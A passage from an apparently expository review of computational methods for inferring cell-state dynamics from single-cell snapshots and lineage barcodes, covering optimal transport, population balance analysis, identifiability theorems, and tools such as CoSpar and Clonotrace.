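|v(xₜ, t) − (y − x)|²

At each point, the network learns the average velocity of all the pairs whose paths pass through it. Training doesn't require simulating full trajectories, so the method can handle many genes.

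With pairing A, every velocity is 1, so the network learns a steady motion. With pairing B, the cell travelling from 0 to 3 reaches state 1 after twenty minutes, where another cell is standing still. The network learns the average of their velocities there, 1.5. Following the learned velocities would still reproduce the marginals, but not the paths of the original pairs. The result of flow matching therefore depends on the coupling it starts from, and a smooth flow is not evidence that the coupling was right.

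Maddu, Chardès and Shelley (2026), in *Learning biophysical models of gene regulation with probability flow matching*, extend the technique to several time points, random motion and cell growth. Joining samples with straight lines makes the velocity jump at each sampling time, so they fit one smooth curve through all the times. They also estimate how the density of cells changes from place to place, which lets them separate the drift from the effect of diffusion once they have assumed a form for the noise. In a test on a simulated landscape, the error in the recovered drift was 0.15 with their curves and 0.59 with cubic splines, a common type of smooth curve. The method also needed about a tenth of the computing time and memory of the team's earlier one.

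The team then modelled 24 regulatory genes in human blood stem cells sampled on days 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. They report that models with very different drift and noise can predict held-out populations about equally well. In their tests, only models with biologically realistic noise also captured how cells choose a fate and respond to changes in their genes. The test that Schiebinger and colleagues used is therefore limited, because predicting a held-out population well does not identify the process that produced it.

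### Millions of cells

For large samples, the coupling table takes up too much memory. Two samples of 275,000 cells need a table of about 76 billion entries, or roughly 300 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Klein, Palla and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping cells through time and space with moscot*, avoid storing it. Their program calculates costs as needed and, for the largest problems, approximates the table as a product of much smaller ones. Memory use then grows in proportion to the number of cells instead of its square. In their comparison, Waddington-OT ran out of memory above 75,000 cells per time point, while moscot handled all 275,000.

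One test of the optimal transport tool moscot used almost 1.7 million cells from mouse embryos at 20 time points between days 3.5 and 13.5. The score measured how well the inferred transitions between tissues and cell types fitted known biology. moscot did about as well as TOME, a method that links similar cells and was designed for this data set, so moscot's larger calculation brought no clear gain on this measure.

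The two methods differed more on growth. Between days 8.0 and 8.25, the single-cell version of TOME implied that more than 19% of cells were dying, whereas the usual figure at this stage is below 10%. moscot's growth rates were more realistic, but Klein and colleagues had tuned them to be. A better test compared each method's growth rates with the activity of cell-division genes in the reprogramming data. The correlation was 0.48 for moscot and 0.13 for the single-cell version of TOME, so moscot's growth rates are better but far from exact.

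### Wide gaps and lost history

When samples are far apart in time, the optimal coupling can be wrong even if growth is known exactly. Suppose two cells sit on opposite sides of a ring and both travel clockwise at 30° per hour. After two hours each has moved 60°, and each early cell is closest to its own later position. After four hours each has moved 120° and is 60° from where the other started. Optimal transport then matches each cell to the other's later position and infers that both moved anticlockwise. An extra sample at two hours would correct the error, because optimal transport would match each cell to itself over both 60° steps.

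Long gaps don't always have this effect. If the whole population shifts by the same amount, as in pairing A, optimal transport finds the right coupling however far the cells move. It can fail when cells from one group end up closer to another group's starting point than to their own. The half-day gaps in the reprogramming study made this less likely, although some fast changes could still have happened between samples. The lymphatic study linked mouse embryos a day apart, at a stage when the embryo changes quickly. Its couplings agreed with a PAGA map, but PAGA also relies on similarity, so both could be wrong in the same way.

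If a population looks the same at every sampling time, the optimal coupling leaves every cell where it is, even if all the cells are moving around a cycle. Schiebinger and colleagues therefore restrict their method to populations that change over time. In *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems*, Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues (2021) adapted optimal transport to a single snapshot of a population in equilibrium, assuming that its cells move through a Waddington landscape.

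More frequent sampling does not help if cells' fates depend on their history in ways the measurements miss. Suppose cells of types A and B both pass through the same measured state on day 1, but each keeps an unmeasured trace of its origin. On day 2, all of A's descendants are neurons and all of B's are support cells. Multiplying the couplings into and out of day 1 assigns each type half neurons and half support cells, which gives the correct marginal at every time point but the wrong ancestry. Detecting this error requires a record of descent, such as an inherited barcode.

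Schiebinger and colleagues accept that gene expression alone probably does not have the Markov property, since past activity can alter how a cell packages its DNA and so affect its later behavior. Measuring this packaging too gives a more complete picture of the cell's state. Klein and colleagues measured gene expression and DNA accessibility in the same cells from the developing mouse pancreas, and used both to calculate the couplings. Their analysis suggested that the gene NEUROD2 regulates the rare epsilon cells, and experiments on human stem cells supported this prediction.

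## What can no method recover from snapshots alone?

Optimal transport needs growth rates that the samples don't contain. It also misses steady movement around a cycle, and it can give cells the wrong ancestors if their fates depend on something unmeasured. *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues, 2018) traces these problems to the relation between how cells move and the distribution that an experiment samples, so they limit every method that starts from snapshots.

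### Cells in and cells out

Their starting point is the population balance equation, which keeps count of the cells in each small region of gene expression space:

∂c/∂t = −∇(cv) + Rc

Here c is the density of cells at a given state, and ∂c/∂t is the rate at which that density changes. The average velocity of the cells there is v, so cv is the flow of cells, and −∇(cv) is the net flow into that state. R is the net rate, per cell, at which division, death, and entry into or exit from the tissue add or remove cells at that state. A snapshot gives an estimate of c, and a series of snapshots also gives ∂c/∂t. The goal is to infer v, but Weinreb and colleagues give four reasons why the data do not determine it.

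Where cells enter and leave largely determines which way they move. Suppose 100 cells lie evenly along a path of length 10 and the population is steady. If five cells a day enter at the left end and five leave at the right, five cells a day pass every point. The density is 10 cells per unit of length, so the cells move right at 0.5 units a day. If they enter at the right and leave at the left, they move left at the same speed. If they enter in the middle and leave in equal numbers at both ends, they move away from the middle at 0.25 units a day. All three cases produce the same snapshot. Laboratory methods can also create entries and exits by accident. For example, when researchers sort cells by a surface marker, a cell enters the data as soon as it starts to make the marker.

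Even a correct v would not determine the paths of single cells, because v is an average over the cells at each state. If v is 0.2 at some state, every cell there may be moving at 0.2, or 60% may be moving at 1 and 40% at −1. In the second case, cells that look the same may be heading for opposite fates.

Rotation leaves no mark on the density at all. Suppose the activities of two genes, x and y, form a round Gaussian cloud, with c proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), and every cell circles the centre with velocity u = (−y, x). The change in density due to this motion is

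−∇(cu) = −u·∇c − c∇·u

If cells have a standard Gaussian density c in two dimensions and move with velocity u = (−y, x), their motion leaves the density unchanged. The gradient of c is −c(x, y), so u·∇c = −c(−xy + xy) = 0. The divergence ∇·u is also 0, so ∇·(cu) = 0. Each cell moves around a circle of constant density, and other cells take its place as it leaves. The snapshot would look the same if the cells circled faster, circled the other way or only jittered. The same is true of an elongated cloud with variances 4 and 1, where the velocity (−2y, x/2) carries cells around ellipses of constant density. An analyst can add any u that satisfies ∇·(cu) = 0 to a solution v and still fit the data.

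The remaining cause is hidden variables. If two groups of cells follow different rules but overlap in gene expression, the snapshot shows only the sum of the two groups. Weinreb and colleagues point out that the property distinguishing the groups may affect at least one measured gene, in which case it is not really hidden. Experiments that record descent, such as those with inherited barcodes, can test whether it does.

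### Population Balance Analysis

To get a single answer, Weinreb and colleagues add assumptions, which they built into a program called Population Balance Analysis (PBA). PBA assumes that there are no hidden variables. It also assumes that random movement is equally strong at every state and in every direction, and that the drift points downhill on a potential F, which excludes rotation. The balance equation becomes

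∂c/∂t = ½D∇²c + ∇(c∇F) + Rc

where D is the diffusivity. The user still has to supply D and R, and the published program assumes a steady population, so that the left side is zero.

PBA first links each cell to its nearest neighbours. It then calculates a potential for every cell,

V = ½ L⁺ R

where L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links, and L⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that L lacks. Finally, it sets up a random walk that steps from cell i to a linked cell j with probability proportional to exp((Vᵢ − Vⱼ)/D).

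If three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, with cells entering at A and leaving at C, then R = (1, 0, −1). With the simplest form of the Laplacian, the potentials are ½, 0 and −½. A walker at B goes to C with probability 73% if D is 1, 52% if D is 10, and almost 100% if D is 0.1. If the entry and exit are swapped, the potentials change sign and these become the probabilities of going to A. The snapshot determines only which cells are linked. The direction comes from R, much as it comes from the root in pseudotime, and D determines how likely the walker is to follow that direction.

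PBA uses the walk to calculate each cell's probability of reaching each final fate and the average time taken to reach its state. Weinreb and colleagues tested both predictions on 200 simulated cells moving down a forked landscape in 50 dimensions. With the correct D and R, predictions correlated with the truth at 0.96 or better. When these inputs were wrong by up to a factor of five, the correlation for time ordering stayed above 0.93, but the correlation for fates could fall to about 0.77. Adding oscillations largely unrelated to fate choice reduced accuracy modestly. In another simulation, the cells oscillated until one gene happened to cross a threshold and fixed their fate. PBA failed to identify which fate the uncommitted cells favoured, and it underestimated how long they spent oscillating.

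The team then applied PBA to 3,803 blood progenitor cells from mouse bone marrow. They took entry and exit rates from the literature and tried a range of values for D, chosen so that the number of cells with several possible fates matched published limits. They compared PBA's predictions with the fates that earlier laboratories had observed after isolating and growing 12 groups of progenitors. The correlation was 0.91 after they excluded one group. Older work had classed that group as a source of megakaryocytes, the cells that make platelets, but PBA predicted that it produced none, and newer studies agreed.

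This is encouraging for a method that used only one snapshot, although its inputs were partly based on the literature. The comparison also used the average fate of each group, so the test would succeed even though the method would assign the same average to two cells with the same gene expression but different hidden biases.

PBA treats drift as the downhill slope of a potential, so the effect of gene i on gene j must equal the effect of gene j on gene i. Two genes that repress each other can satisfy this rule, but a negative feedback loop, in which one gene activates another that represses it, cannot. Weinreb and colleagues call it a paradox that such an unrealistic picture of regulation gives realistic predictions of cell fate, and they leave it unresolved.

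### Populations at equilibrium

Even if a landscape really does drive the cells, a population at equilibrium does not show how fast they move. Consider two processes in one dimension:

dX = −X dt + dW

dY = −10Y dt + √10 dW

Both pull cells towards 0 while noise pushes them away. If the pull is k and the diffusivity is σ² (the same quantity as D above), the variance V of a population centred on 0 changes at the rate

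dV/dt = σ² − 2kV

When the variance is ½, its rate of change is 1 − 1 = 0 for X and 10 − 10 = 0 for Y. Both processes therefore leave the distribution N(0, ½), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½, unchanged, even though Y runs ten times as fast as X. In general, multiplying the potential and the diffusivity by the same positive number doesn't change the equilibrium, so snapshots taken at equilibrium cannot reveal the speed, however many there are.

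If the population instead starts with a variance of 1, the two processes look different immediately. After 0.1 units of time, the variance is 0.91 under X and 0.57 under Y.

Researchers already knew that snapshots determine the drift of a gradient flow if the diffusivity is known, and methods such as Global Waddington-OT rely on this. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics* that the marginals of a gradient flow with constant diffusivity determine both the drift and the diffusivity if and only if the population is out of equilibrium. The theorem assumes exact marginals at every moment, drift and diffusivity that do not change with time, and no cell division or death.

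The variance equation shows why this works. Suppose the variance is 1 and falling at a rate of 1. A pull of 1 with a diffusivity of 1 fits, because 1 − 2 = −1. A pull of 2 with a diffusivity of 3 also fits, because 3 − 4 = −1. But once the variance has fallen to 0.75, the first process shrinks it at a rate of 0.5 and the second leaves it unchanged. The two processes change the variance at the same rate only when it is 1, so snapshots of a population whose variance keeps changing can distinguish them.

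The general proof follows the same route. Suppose two gradient flows, with potentials Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ and diffusivities σ₁² and σ₂², produce the same marginals p at all times. If the diffusivities are equal, the earlier result implies that the drifts are equal too. If σ₁² is larger, subtracting one flow's equation for p from the other's gives

0 = ∇·(p∇(Ψ₁ − Ψ₂)) + ½(σ₁² − σ₂²)∇²p

This is the condition for p to be the equilibrium of a third process, whose potential and diffusivity are the differences between those of the first two. Such a process has at most one equilibrium, so every marginal must be that same distribution, which means the population never changed.

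Real experiments have only a few sampling times, so Guan and colleagues add a corollary for three marginals. It assumes that the true process belongs to a countable set of candidates (one that can be written as a list), such as all the processes a computer can represent. The candidates have smooth potentials and start from the same distribution, and the three sampling times are drawn at random from three successive intervals. If the three marginals differ from one another, then with probability 1 only one candidate fits them all. Two different candidates might have the same marginal at isolated moments, but a randomly chosen time has probability zero of being one of them. If their marginals agreed at infinitely many moments in each interval, both candidates would already be at equilibrium, and the later marginals would be identical.

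Restricting the candidates to a countable list is a mild mathematical condition, but it is less reassuring for laboratory work because the list can contain almost indistinguishable candidates and the corollary requires exact marginals. Guan and colleagues say there is still no theory for finite, noisy samples.

The theorem also depends on the rules staying fixed over time. The process dX = dW, starting from 0, has variance t at time t. So does dY = −(Y/t) dt + √3 dW, because its noise adds variance at rate 3 while its pull toward 0 removes variance at rate 2. The pull weakens as 1/t, which keeps these rates constant, so the population spreads in the same way under both processes. If the rules change only at separate moments, the theorem still applies to each stretch between them.

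### Sinks and sources that aren't there

Most methods nevertheless require the user to set the diffusivity in advance, and a wrong value distorts the drift. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a flat landscape, where cells move only at random, and a diffusivity of 0.2, so the variance grows by 0.2 per unit of time. An analyst who assumes 0.4 expects the variance to grow twice as fast, so when the variance is 1, the fit needs an inward drift of −0.1x to match the actual growth, since 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. An analyst who assumes 0.1 needs an outward drift of 0.05x instead. A biologist could mistake the sink created by the overestimate for a stable cell type, and the source created by the underestimate for an unstable progenitor.

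Guan and colleagues therefore wrote a program, nn-APPEX, that estimates the diffusivity along with the drift. It repeats three steps:

1. Reconstruct paths through all the samples with a Schrödinger bridge, using the current drift and diffusivity as the reference process.
2. Train a neural network to predict the drift from each step of these paths.
3. Set the diffusivity from the movement that the drift leaves unexplained. In one dimension, this is the average squared leftover divided by the time between samples.

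Waddington-OT reconstructs the paths once, with a driftless reference. SBIRR, an intermediate method, updates the drift at each round but keeps the diffusivity fixed, as Zhang's reference fitting does. In nn-APPEX, the mismatch between the paths and the fitted process cannot increase from one round to the next, but nobody has proved that the method always reaches the true values.

The team simulated five two-dimensional landscapes with a diffusivity of 0.2 and gave each method three snapshots of 2,000 points. The initial guess for the diffusivity was wrong by up to a factor of ten. On a simple bowl-shaped landscape, SBIRR's mean error in the drift was 1.15 times the size of the true drift, and nn-APPEX's was 0.13. The medians were closer, at 0.19 and 0.07, because SBIRR often did reasonably well but failed badly from some starting guesses. On the wavy plateau landscape, the medians were almost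 the same (0.21 and 0.20). When the simulated population began at equilibrium, every method failed, as the theory predicts.

These simulations were easier than real experiments in one respect. They moved the same 2,000 points from one time to the next, so each point's true partner was in the next sample. Real samples lack these partners, which adds error that this test did not include.

A test on real data used human embryonic stem cells sampled at 0, 12, 24, 36 and 72 hours, with 66 to 172 cells each time. Each method was fitted to the samples at 0, 24 and 72 hours and used to predict the other two. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and real populations (lower is better), with standard errors.

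| Method | 12 hours | 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Waddington-OT | 0.803 ± 0.039 | 1.492 ± 0.081 |
| SBIRR | 0.694 ± 0.021 | 1.473 ± 0.033 |
| nn-APPEX | 0.683 ± 0.021 | 1.470 ± 0.040 |
| nn-APPEX, diffusivity varying with time | 0.678 ± 0.022 | 1.454 ± 0.033 |

Guan and colleagues describe the gain from learning the diffusivity as small but noticeable. The gain is smaller than the standard errors, so this data set gives little evidence for it. Like other tests on held-out populations, this one also can't show whether the inferred drift is correct.

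### Circulating drift and uneven noise

Cells with feedback loops do not follow a gradient flow, so the theorem does not cover them. The best-understood case beyond it is linear drift, where the drift is a matrix A multiplied by the state:

dX = AX dt + G dW

The matrix G lets noise be stronger in some directions than in others and affect several genes together. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots* when the marginals determine A and the noise.

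If the noise is equally strong in every direction, ambiguity arises only when the same rotation leaves every marginal unchanged. Rotation here includes motion around ellipses. For example, a population that starts at a single point and spreads evenly is a round cloud at all times. Adding a rotation to its drift leaves the cloud unchanged, so even a continuous record of the population would not reveal the rotation.

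However, this kind of ambiguity is fragile. If the noise is stronger along one axis, the cloud becomes elongated, and snapshots can show its long axis turning as the cells rotate. If the cloud's centre lies away from the point the cells circle around, snapshots can also show the centre moving. The 2024 paper proves that for almost every choice of A and G, the changing covariances alone determine both A and the strength of the noise in each direction, whatever the starting distribution. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible choices, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

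This result is reassuring, but inferring a system close to an exception will still take very many cells. The proof also assumes continuous sampling. More seriously for biology, a linear system can't have several separate stable states, so it can't describe a cell committing to one of several fates.

If the noise can differ between directions, snapshots can also leave the speed of one gene undetermined even when the population as a whole is out of equilibrium. Suppose one gene has settled at a variance of 1 while all the others are still changing. A pull of ½ with a diffusivity of 1 keeps it there, and so does a pull of 2 with a diffusivity of 4. With equal noise in every direction, as in the 2026 theorem, the settled gene's diffusivity could be inferred from the changing genes.

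Methods for nonlinear drift often make the answer unique by adding a preference for some drifts over others. In *Inferring biological processes with intrinsic noise from cross-sectional data*, Maddu, Chardès and Shelley (2024) penalise drifts that change sharply from state to state. They proved that this gives exactly one solution for linear systems with Gaussian populations. In a ten-dimensional simulation with a strong rotation, they recovered the drift with an error of about 9% from ten snapshots of 8,000 points each. But the method found the rotation only in the four or so directions in which the population's centre had moved most. The penalty set it to zero in the others, so a unique answer can be partly a consequence of the penalty.

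Noise can also depend on the state, because a gene that makes more RNA usually has larger random fluctuations. If cells in a closed region have no drift but half the diffusivity in one place, their equilibrium density there is twice as high, because they leave that place more slowly. A method that assumes equal noise everywhere will wrongly infer a valley in the landscape there.

Maddu and colleagues say that an analyst cannot infer both the force and the noise from snapshots without prior knowledge of one of them. This does not contradict the theorem about gradient flows, because Maddu and colleagues allow noise that varies with state and forces that circulate. They take the form of the noise from the chemistry of gene expression and infer only the force.

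In *Ordered Diffusion Kernels*, Soulsby, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) suggest taking the direction from a pseudotime and fitting only two numbers per cell, the speed and the noise. The direction is then only as reliable as the pseudotime, and they have tested the method only on synthetic data.

### Following one individual through time

A researcher who can follow one individual over time avoids several of these limits. A saved training run has no births or deaths, so R drops out of the balance equation. Rotation is visible because the individual returns to where it was. The researcher can also distinguish processes X and Y at equilibrium, where both have variance ½. The correlation between an individual's positions 0.1 time units apart is 0.90 under X and 0.37 under Y, so recording the same individual twice, in enough repeats, is sufficient to tell them apart.

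Changes between observations can go undetected, even when individual cells are tracked. Guan and colleagues describe a population spread evenly over a square that rotates between samples. A quarter turn leaves the square looking the same, so snapshots would miss it. Tracking one cell would reveal the quarter turn, but not any additional full turns. Likewise, checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would not show an oscillation in a network's weights that repeats exactly every 1,000 steps.

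A path also gives information only about the places it visits. Suppose an individual starts at (1, −1) and noise pushes it only along the line y = −x. One rule gives it the drift (x + 2y, x), and another gives (x/3 + 4y/3, 2x/3 − y/3). Both equal (−x, x) on that line, so the individual never leaves the line and even a perfect record of its path can't distinguish the rules. For a network, a researcher can get the missing information by computing the gradient at points that training never reached.

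No method can fully recover the noise matrix G either, because different matrices G produce statistically identical paths if they have the same product GGᵀ. A nonzero off-diagonal entry of GGᵀ means that two variables share a source of noise, but it does not identify the source.

Checkpoints can also leave variables hidden, such as the optimiser's running averages when only the weights are saved. Finally, a single run does not cleanly separate drift from chance. If a weight moves by 3 between two checkpoints, drift may account for all 3, or for 1 with chance adding the other 2. A long record could separate drift from chance if the rules stayed the same, but the learning rate usually changes during training and the weights keep moving into new regions.

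## What do inherited DNA barcodes show that snapshots miss?

Snapshots contain no record of descent, so the methods described so far have to infer it from similarity. Biologists can create a record by giving each starting cell a unique DNA sequence, or barcode, that all its descendants inherit. Cells that carry the same barcode form a clone. They can then check inferred ancestry against recorded ancestry and test whether two cells that look alike have the same future.

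### How a barcode records ancestry

1. The laboratory prepares a large library of viruses, each carrying a different random stretch of DNA, the barcode.
2. A virus infects a cell and inserts its barcode into the cell's genome.
3. The cell copies the barcode with the rest of its DNA each time it divides, so both daughters inherit it.
4. The barcode lies within a gene that the cell keeps active, so its sequence also appears in mRNA.
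5. Single-cell sequencing reads the barcode along with the cell's other mRNA.

Sequencing barcoded cells produces the usual table of counts plus a column naming each cell's clone, so a single run gives both state and ancestry. *Advancements in prospective single-cell lineage barcoding and their applications in research* reports that the first barcoding experiments had only 100 different sequences, whereas current libraries contain thousands to millions. By June 2024, *scLTdb* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contained 109 data sets that pair barcodes with single-cell measurements, covering 2.8 million cells.

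A fixed barcode of this kind shows which cells descend from the same founder, but not which of them are sisters and which are cousins. *Single-Cell Approaches to Deconvolute the Development of HSCs* describes an alternative, the evolving barcode, which keeps changing as the cells divide. Usually, a gene-editing enzyme cuts a row of target sites and leaves small permanent changes. If one cell has changes A and B, another has A and C, and a third has only D, the first two probably share an ancestor that the third does not. Repeating this comparison over many cells produces a family tree.

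The tree depends on each change having happened only once. If the same change arose separately in two branches, the method would join cells that are not close relatives. In *Decoding cell fate*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025) list this and barcodes missed by sequencing as sources of wrong trees. Some laboratories now combine a fixed barcode with an evolving one, so that errors in the edits cannot move a cell into the wrong clone. Others insert fixed barcodes in several rounds. In one study of cells changing type over 28 days, researchers added barcodes on days 0, 3 and 13 to mark clones within clones.

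Researchers cannot insert barcodes into patients' cells before a disease begins, but some cells have natural ones. Each new T cell, a type of immune cell, assembles a nearly unique receptor gene and passes it to its descendants. Chance mutations also mark descent in any tissue, but are too rare to give a detailed family tree, according to Zhou and colleagues.

### Sister cells in a blood experiment

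In *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020) used fixed barcodes to link the early state of blood cells to their later fate. Sequencing destroys a cell, so the team inferred its fate from sister cells carrying the same barcode. They barcoded blood stem and progenitor cells from mice and let them divide in culture. They sequenced some of the cells on day 2, let the rest grow, and took further samples on days 4 and 6.

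If a clone has one cell in the day 2 sample and five neutrophils in the day 6 sample, the day 2 cell probably resembled the ancestor of those neutrophils. Repeating this for thousands of clones shows where the future neutrophils lie on the map of early gene expression. By the end of the experiment, the cells had developed into ten recognisable types, including red blood cells, platelet-producing megakaryocytes, and two kinds of white blood cell, neutrophils and monocytes. The team also transplanted barcoded cells into mice to study the same question.

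The early transcriptome (the full set of a cell's mRNA) did contain information about fate. Regions of the map that looked continuous held cells already biased towards different types. Weinreb and colleagues also found that monocytes arise by two routes, one through cells resembling neutrophils and the other through cells resembling dendritic cells. Mature monocytes keep traces of the route they took, but an analyst with only the late snapshot would see one cell type with some internal variation.

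### The same clone in two wells

The team then asked whether the early transcriptome contains all the information about fate that a cell has. They divided clones between separate wells, and in the transplant experiment between separate mice, and compared the outcomes. If the measured state determines a cell's prospects, the outcome in one well should add nothing to a prediction made from that state:

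P(fate in well 2 | early state, fate in well 1) = P(fate in well 2 | early state)

This equation allows for chance, provided that any remaining randomness is independent in the two wells. In an idealised experiment, all the early cells could have the same measured state, with half of the clones in each well becoming neutrophils and the other half monocytes.

| What decides the fate | Best prediction from the early state | Agreement between wells |
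|---|---|---|
| Chance, separately in each well | 50% | 50% |
| A hidden inherited bias of 90% towards one fate | 50% | 82% |
| A hidden inherited commitment | 50% | 100% |

In the middle row, both wells follow the bias with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both go against it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree with probability 0.82.

In the real experiment, the fate of a cell's separated sisters predicted its outcome better than the early transcriptome did. Weinreb and colleagues concluded that cells have intrinsic fate biases that single-cell RNA sequencing does not detect. This is direct evidence for the hidden variables that theory had only allowed for. It is a problem for every method that assumes cells with the same measured expression have the same prospects. Such a method can still predict the population correctly while misjudging individual cells.

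The result does not identify the hidden variable, which may be ordinary gene expression that the sequencing missed. Suppose a gene is active in every future neutrophil and in no future monocyte, but sequencing captures an average of only half a molecule of its mRNA per active cell. It will then detect none in e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the future neutrophils. If the two fates are equally common, a prediction based on this gene would be right for about 70% of cells, even though the gene marks the fate perfectly. The sister in the early sample may also have drifted away from the state of the cell that left descendants, which would also weaken the prediction from the transcriptome.

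Sisters could also agree without having inherited anything, because cells that grow side by side receive similar signals. Separate wells rule this out for the period after the split, but the sisters spent the previous two days in the same culture, where a signal could have left a lasting mark on the whole clone. That mark would still be a hidden variable from day 2 onwards, but the cells would have acquired it from their surroundings instead of being different from the start.

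Finally, the bias could be in something other than mRNA, such as proteins or the packaging of the DNA. One way to separate these explanations is to measure more molecules per cell and see whether the advantage of the sisters shrinks. (The closest equivalent for a neural network is to continue several runs from one checkpoint.)

### Scoring the snapshot methods against the clones

With known clones, the team could test methods that used only the snapshots. Pseudotime measured progress well, as cells moved through it steadily and at a consistent pace. It could have failed badly if cells often paused or turned back. Methods that predict fate did less well. Population Balance Analysis and Waddington-OT both dated the choice of fate later than the clonal data indicated, because they could detect it only once the cells' expression had visibly diverged.

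Wang and Klein, in *Learning dynamics by computational integration of single cell genomic and lineage information*, point out that the 2020 benchmark used clonal information to tune Waddington-OT's growth rates. When they ran Waddington-OT without that information, its predictions were worse. A laboratory without barcodes can't do this tuning, so the later result is the better guide to normal use.

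Wang and Klein also tested how well several approaches predict whether an early cell in these data is biased towards monocytes or neutrophils. They estimated each early cell's true bias from all the clones, then correlated these estimates with each approach's predictions.

| Information used | Correlation with the clonal fate bias |
|---|---|
| Gene expression only, optimal transport | 0.51–0.54 |
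| Gene expression only, CoSpar | 0.69 |
| Gene expression and day 6 clones, CoSpar | 0.68 |
| Upper limit | 0.72 |

CoSpar is their own program. To estimate the upper limit, they used half of the early cells with known biases to predict the biases of the other half from similarity in gene expression. Even with the biases of similar cells known, the prediction accounted for only about half of the variance (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Hidden variables probably explain some of the rest, but so does noise in the "true" biases, which are estimated from the small number of descendants that the laboratory recovers from each clone.

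CoSpar scored as well without barcodes as with them in the table, but its score without them depended heavily on how the analyst measured the distance between cells. The best measure for these data was not the best for another experiment, and Wang and Klein could pick the right one only because they had the clones to check it against. When CoSpar used clones from day 6 alone, the choice of measure hardly mattered.

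### Methods that use both

Barcodes alone leave gaps, because most clones have few sampled cells and a clone links groups of cells instead of individuals. If a clone has early cells X and Y and late cells M and N, its barcode doesn't reveal whether X leads to M or to N. CoSpar fills the gap with two assumptions. A cell can reach only a few later states (sparsity), and similar cells have similar fates (coherence). It looks for a table T, in which T(i, j) is the fraction of the descendants of a cell in state i that end in state j, by minimising

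‖T‖₁ + α‖LT‖₂ subject to ‖P(t₂) − P(t₁)T‖₂ ≤ ε

The first term is small when T has few large entries. L is the graph Laplacian of the similarity graph, so the second term is small when neighbouring cells have similar rows in T. P(t) records how each clone is spread over the states at time t, and the constraint makes T reproduce the observed clones to within ε. The program approximates the solution by repeating three steps:

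1. Drop the small entries of T.
2. Keep only transitions within a clone.
3. Average the result over similar cells.

Suppose a second clone has an early cell that resembles X and late cells that all resemble N. Averaging strengthens the link from X to N, and after a few rounds the program drops the link from X to M.

In simulations with 1,000 clones, CoSpar's estimates of how far cells move between samples fell within three standard deviations of the true value 98% of the time, and accuracy was similar with as few as 30 barcodes. A stricter test used the 28-day experiment in which fibroblasts turn into cells resembling the early gut lining. Wang and colleagues kept only the tenth of the clones with the weakest bias towards successful or failed conversion. From these, CoSpar found 73 of the 100 genes that the full data had linked to the outcome, while the original study's method found 25. With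 clones from the last day only, CoSpar's estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with the known bias, compared with 0.61 without clones and 0.53 for optimal transport.

The team also tested a CoSpar prediction in the laboratory, using human stem cells developing into lung cells. According to CoSpar, the least committed cells on day 17 were those with an active receptor for the signalling protein LIF. The researchers added LIF from day 17 to day 19. By day 29 there were about three times as many cells as usual, but the share that had become the intended lung type fell to about a fifth of its usual level. This confirms that LIF signalling matters at that stage, but not that CoSpar assigned the right fate to each cell.

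CoSpar's coherence assumption is that similar cells have similar fates, which the sister-cell results contradicted. The program therefore learns the average fate of each measured state, and cannot detect when two groups of cells with the same expression are developing toward different fates.

*Deciphering Cell Fate and Clonal Dynamics via Integrative Single-Cell Lineage Modeling* (Fu, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) introduced Clonotrace, which avoids this by comparing whole clones. It describes each clone by how its cells are spread over the map of gene expression, smooths that spread over neighbouring cells, and measures the distance between each pair of clones with optimal transport. It then groups similar clones into "clonotype profiles". Two cells with the same expression can belong to different profiles if their relatives are in different places on the map.

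Fu and colleagues tested this by assigning real blood cells to simulated clones. Clones in one group could produce both monocytes and neutrophils, and clones in the other could produce only monocytes. Clonotrace's probabilities correlated with the true ones at 0.89 for the first group and 0.79 for the second. It found 1,199 of the 1,898 genes that separated the groups at the fork, with 154 false positives. In a harder simulation with T cells, where the groups overlapped heavily, the correlation was 0.66 and it found 183 of 776 genes.

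They also used it on cancer cells that a laboratory had barcoded, exposed to a chemical that mimics a lack of oxygen, and sampled at day 0, day 10 and week 5. The cells changed sharply by day 10 and then moved back towards their original state. Diffusion pseudotime, rooted in the day 0 cells, placed the week 5 cells between the day 0 and day 10 cells. A pseudotime computed over the clones ordered the three time points correctly, but it still needed a root, which Fu and colleagues chose from the day 0 data.

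On the 2020 blood data, Clonotrace separated monocytes from single-fate clones and monocytes from two-fate clones, which it could not do with expression alone. Its map uses the clones to decide which cells are neighbours, so the map is not independent evidence of this separation. The gene comparisons are more informative. Among cells at the start of the monocyte branch, 2,098 genes differed between two-fate clones and the others. Many of the differences were small, and the cutoff for a notable one was a tenth of a standard deviation. A gene at that cutoff would identify a cell's group correctly only about 52% of the time. This fits the idea that some of the "hidden" information is in the mRNA but is too faint to detect in a single cell.

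### Where barcodes go wrong

Clones contain errors, even though researchers often treat them as the ground truth for other methods. One source of error is that two founders can receive the same barcode. If 50 cells each take one of 100 equally common barcodes, the chance that a given cell shares its barcode with another is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or 39%. With 10,000 cells and a million barcodes it is about 1%. In real libraries some barcodes are more common than others, which raises the chance, so analysts discard suspicious barcodes before they define clones. *Single‐Cell Mitochondrial Lineage Tracing Decodes Fate Decision and Spatial Clonal Architecture*, a study of blood organoids, gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. When two batches of stem cells were barcoded separately, only 4 of 7,361 barcodes appeared in both.

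Missing cells can make a clone look committed to one cell type when it isn't. If a founder produces equal numbers of monocytes and neutrophils and the laboratory recovers two of its descendants, they will be the same type half of the time. With ten descendants, the chance is 0.2%. Fu and colleagues therefore defined their profiles in the simulations from clones with at least ten cells, but this favours clones that grow quickly. In their data from 44 brain tumour patients, only 971 clones among 129,465 T cells were large enough.

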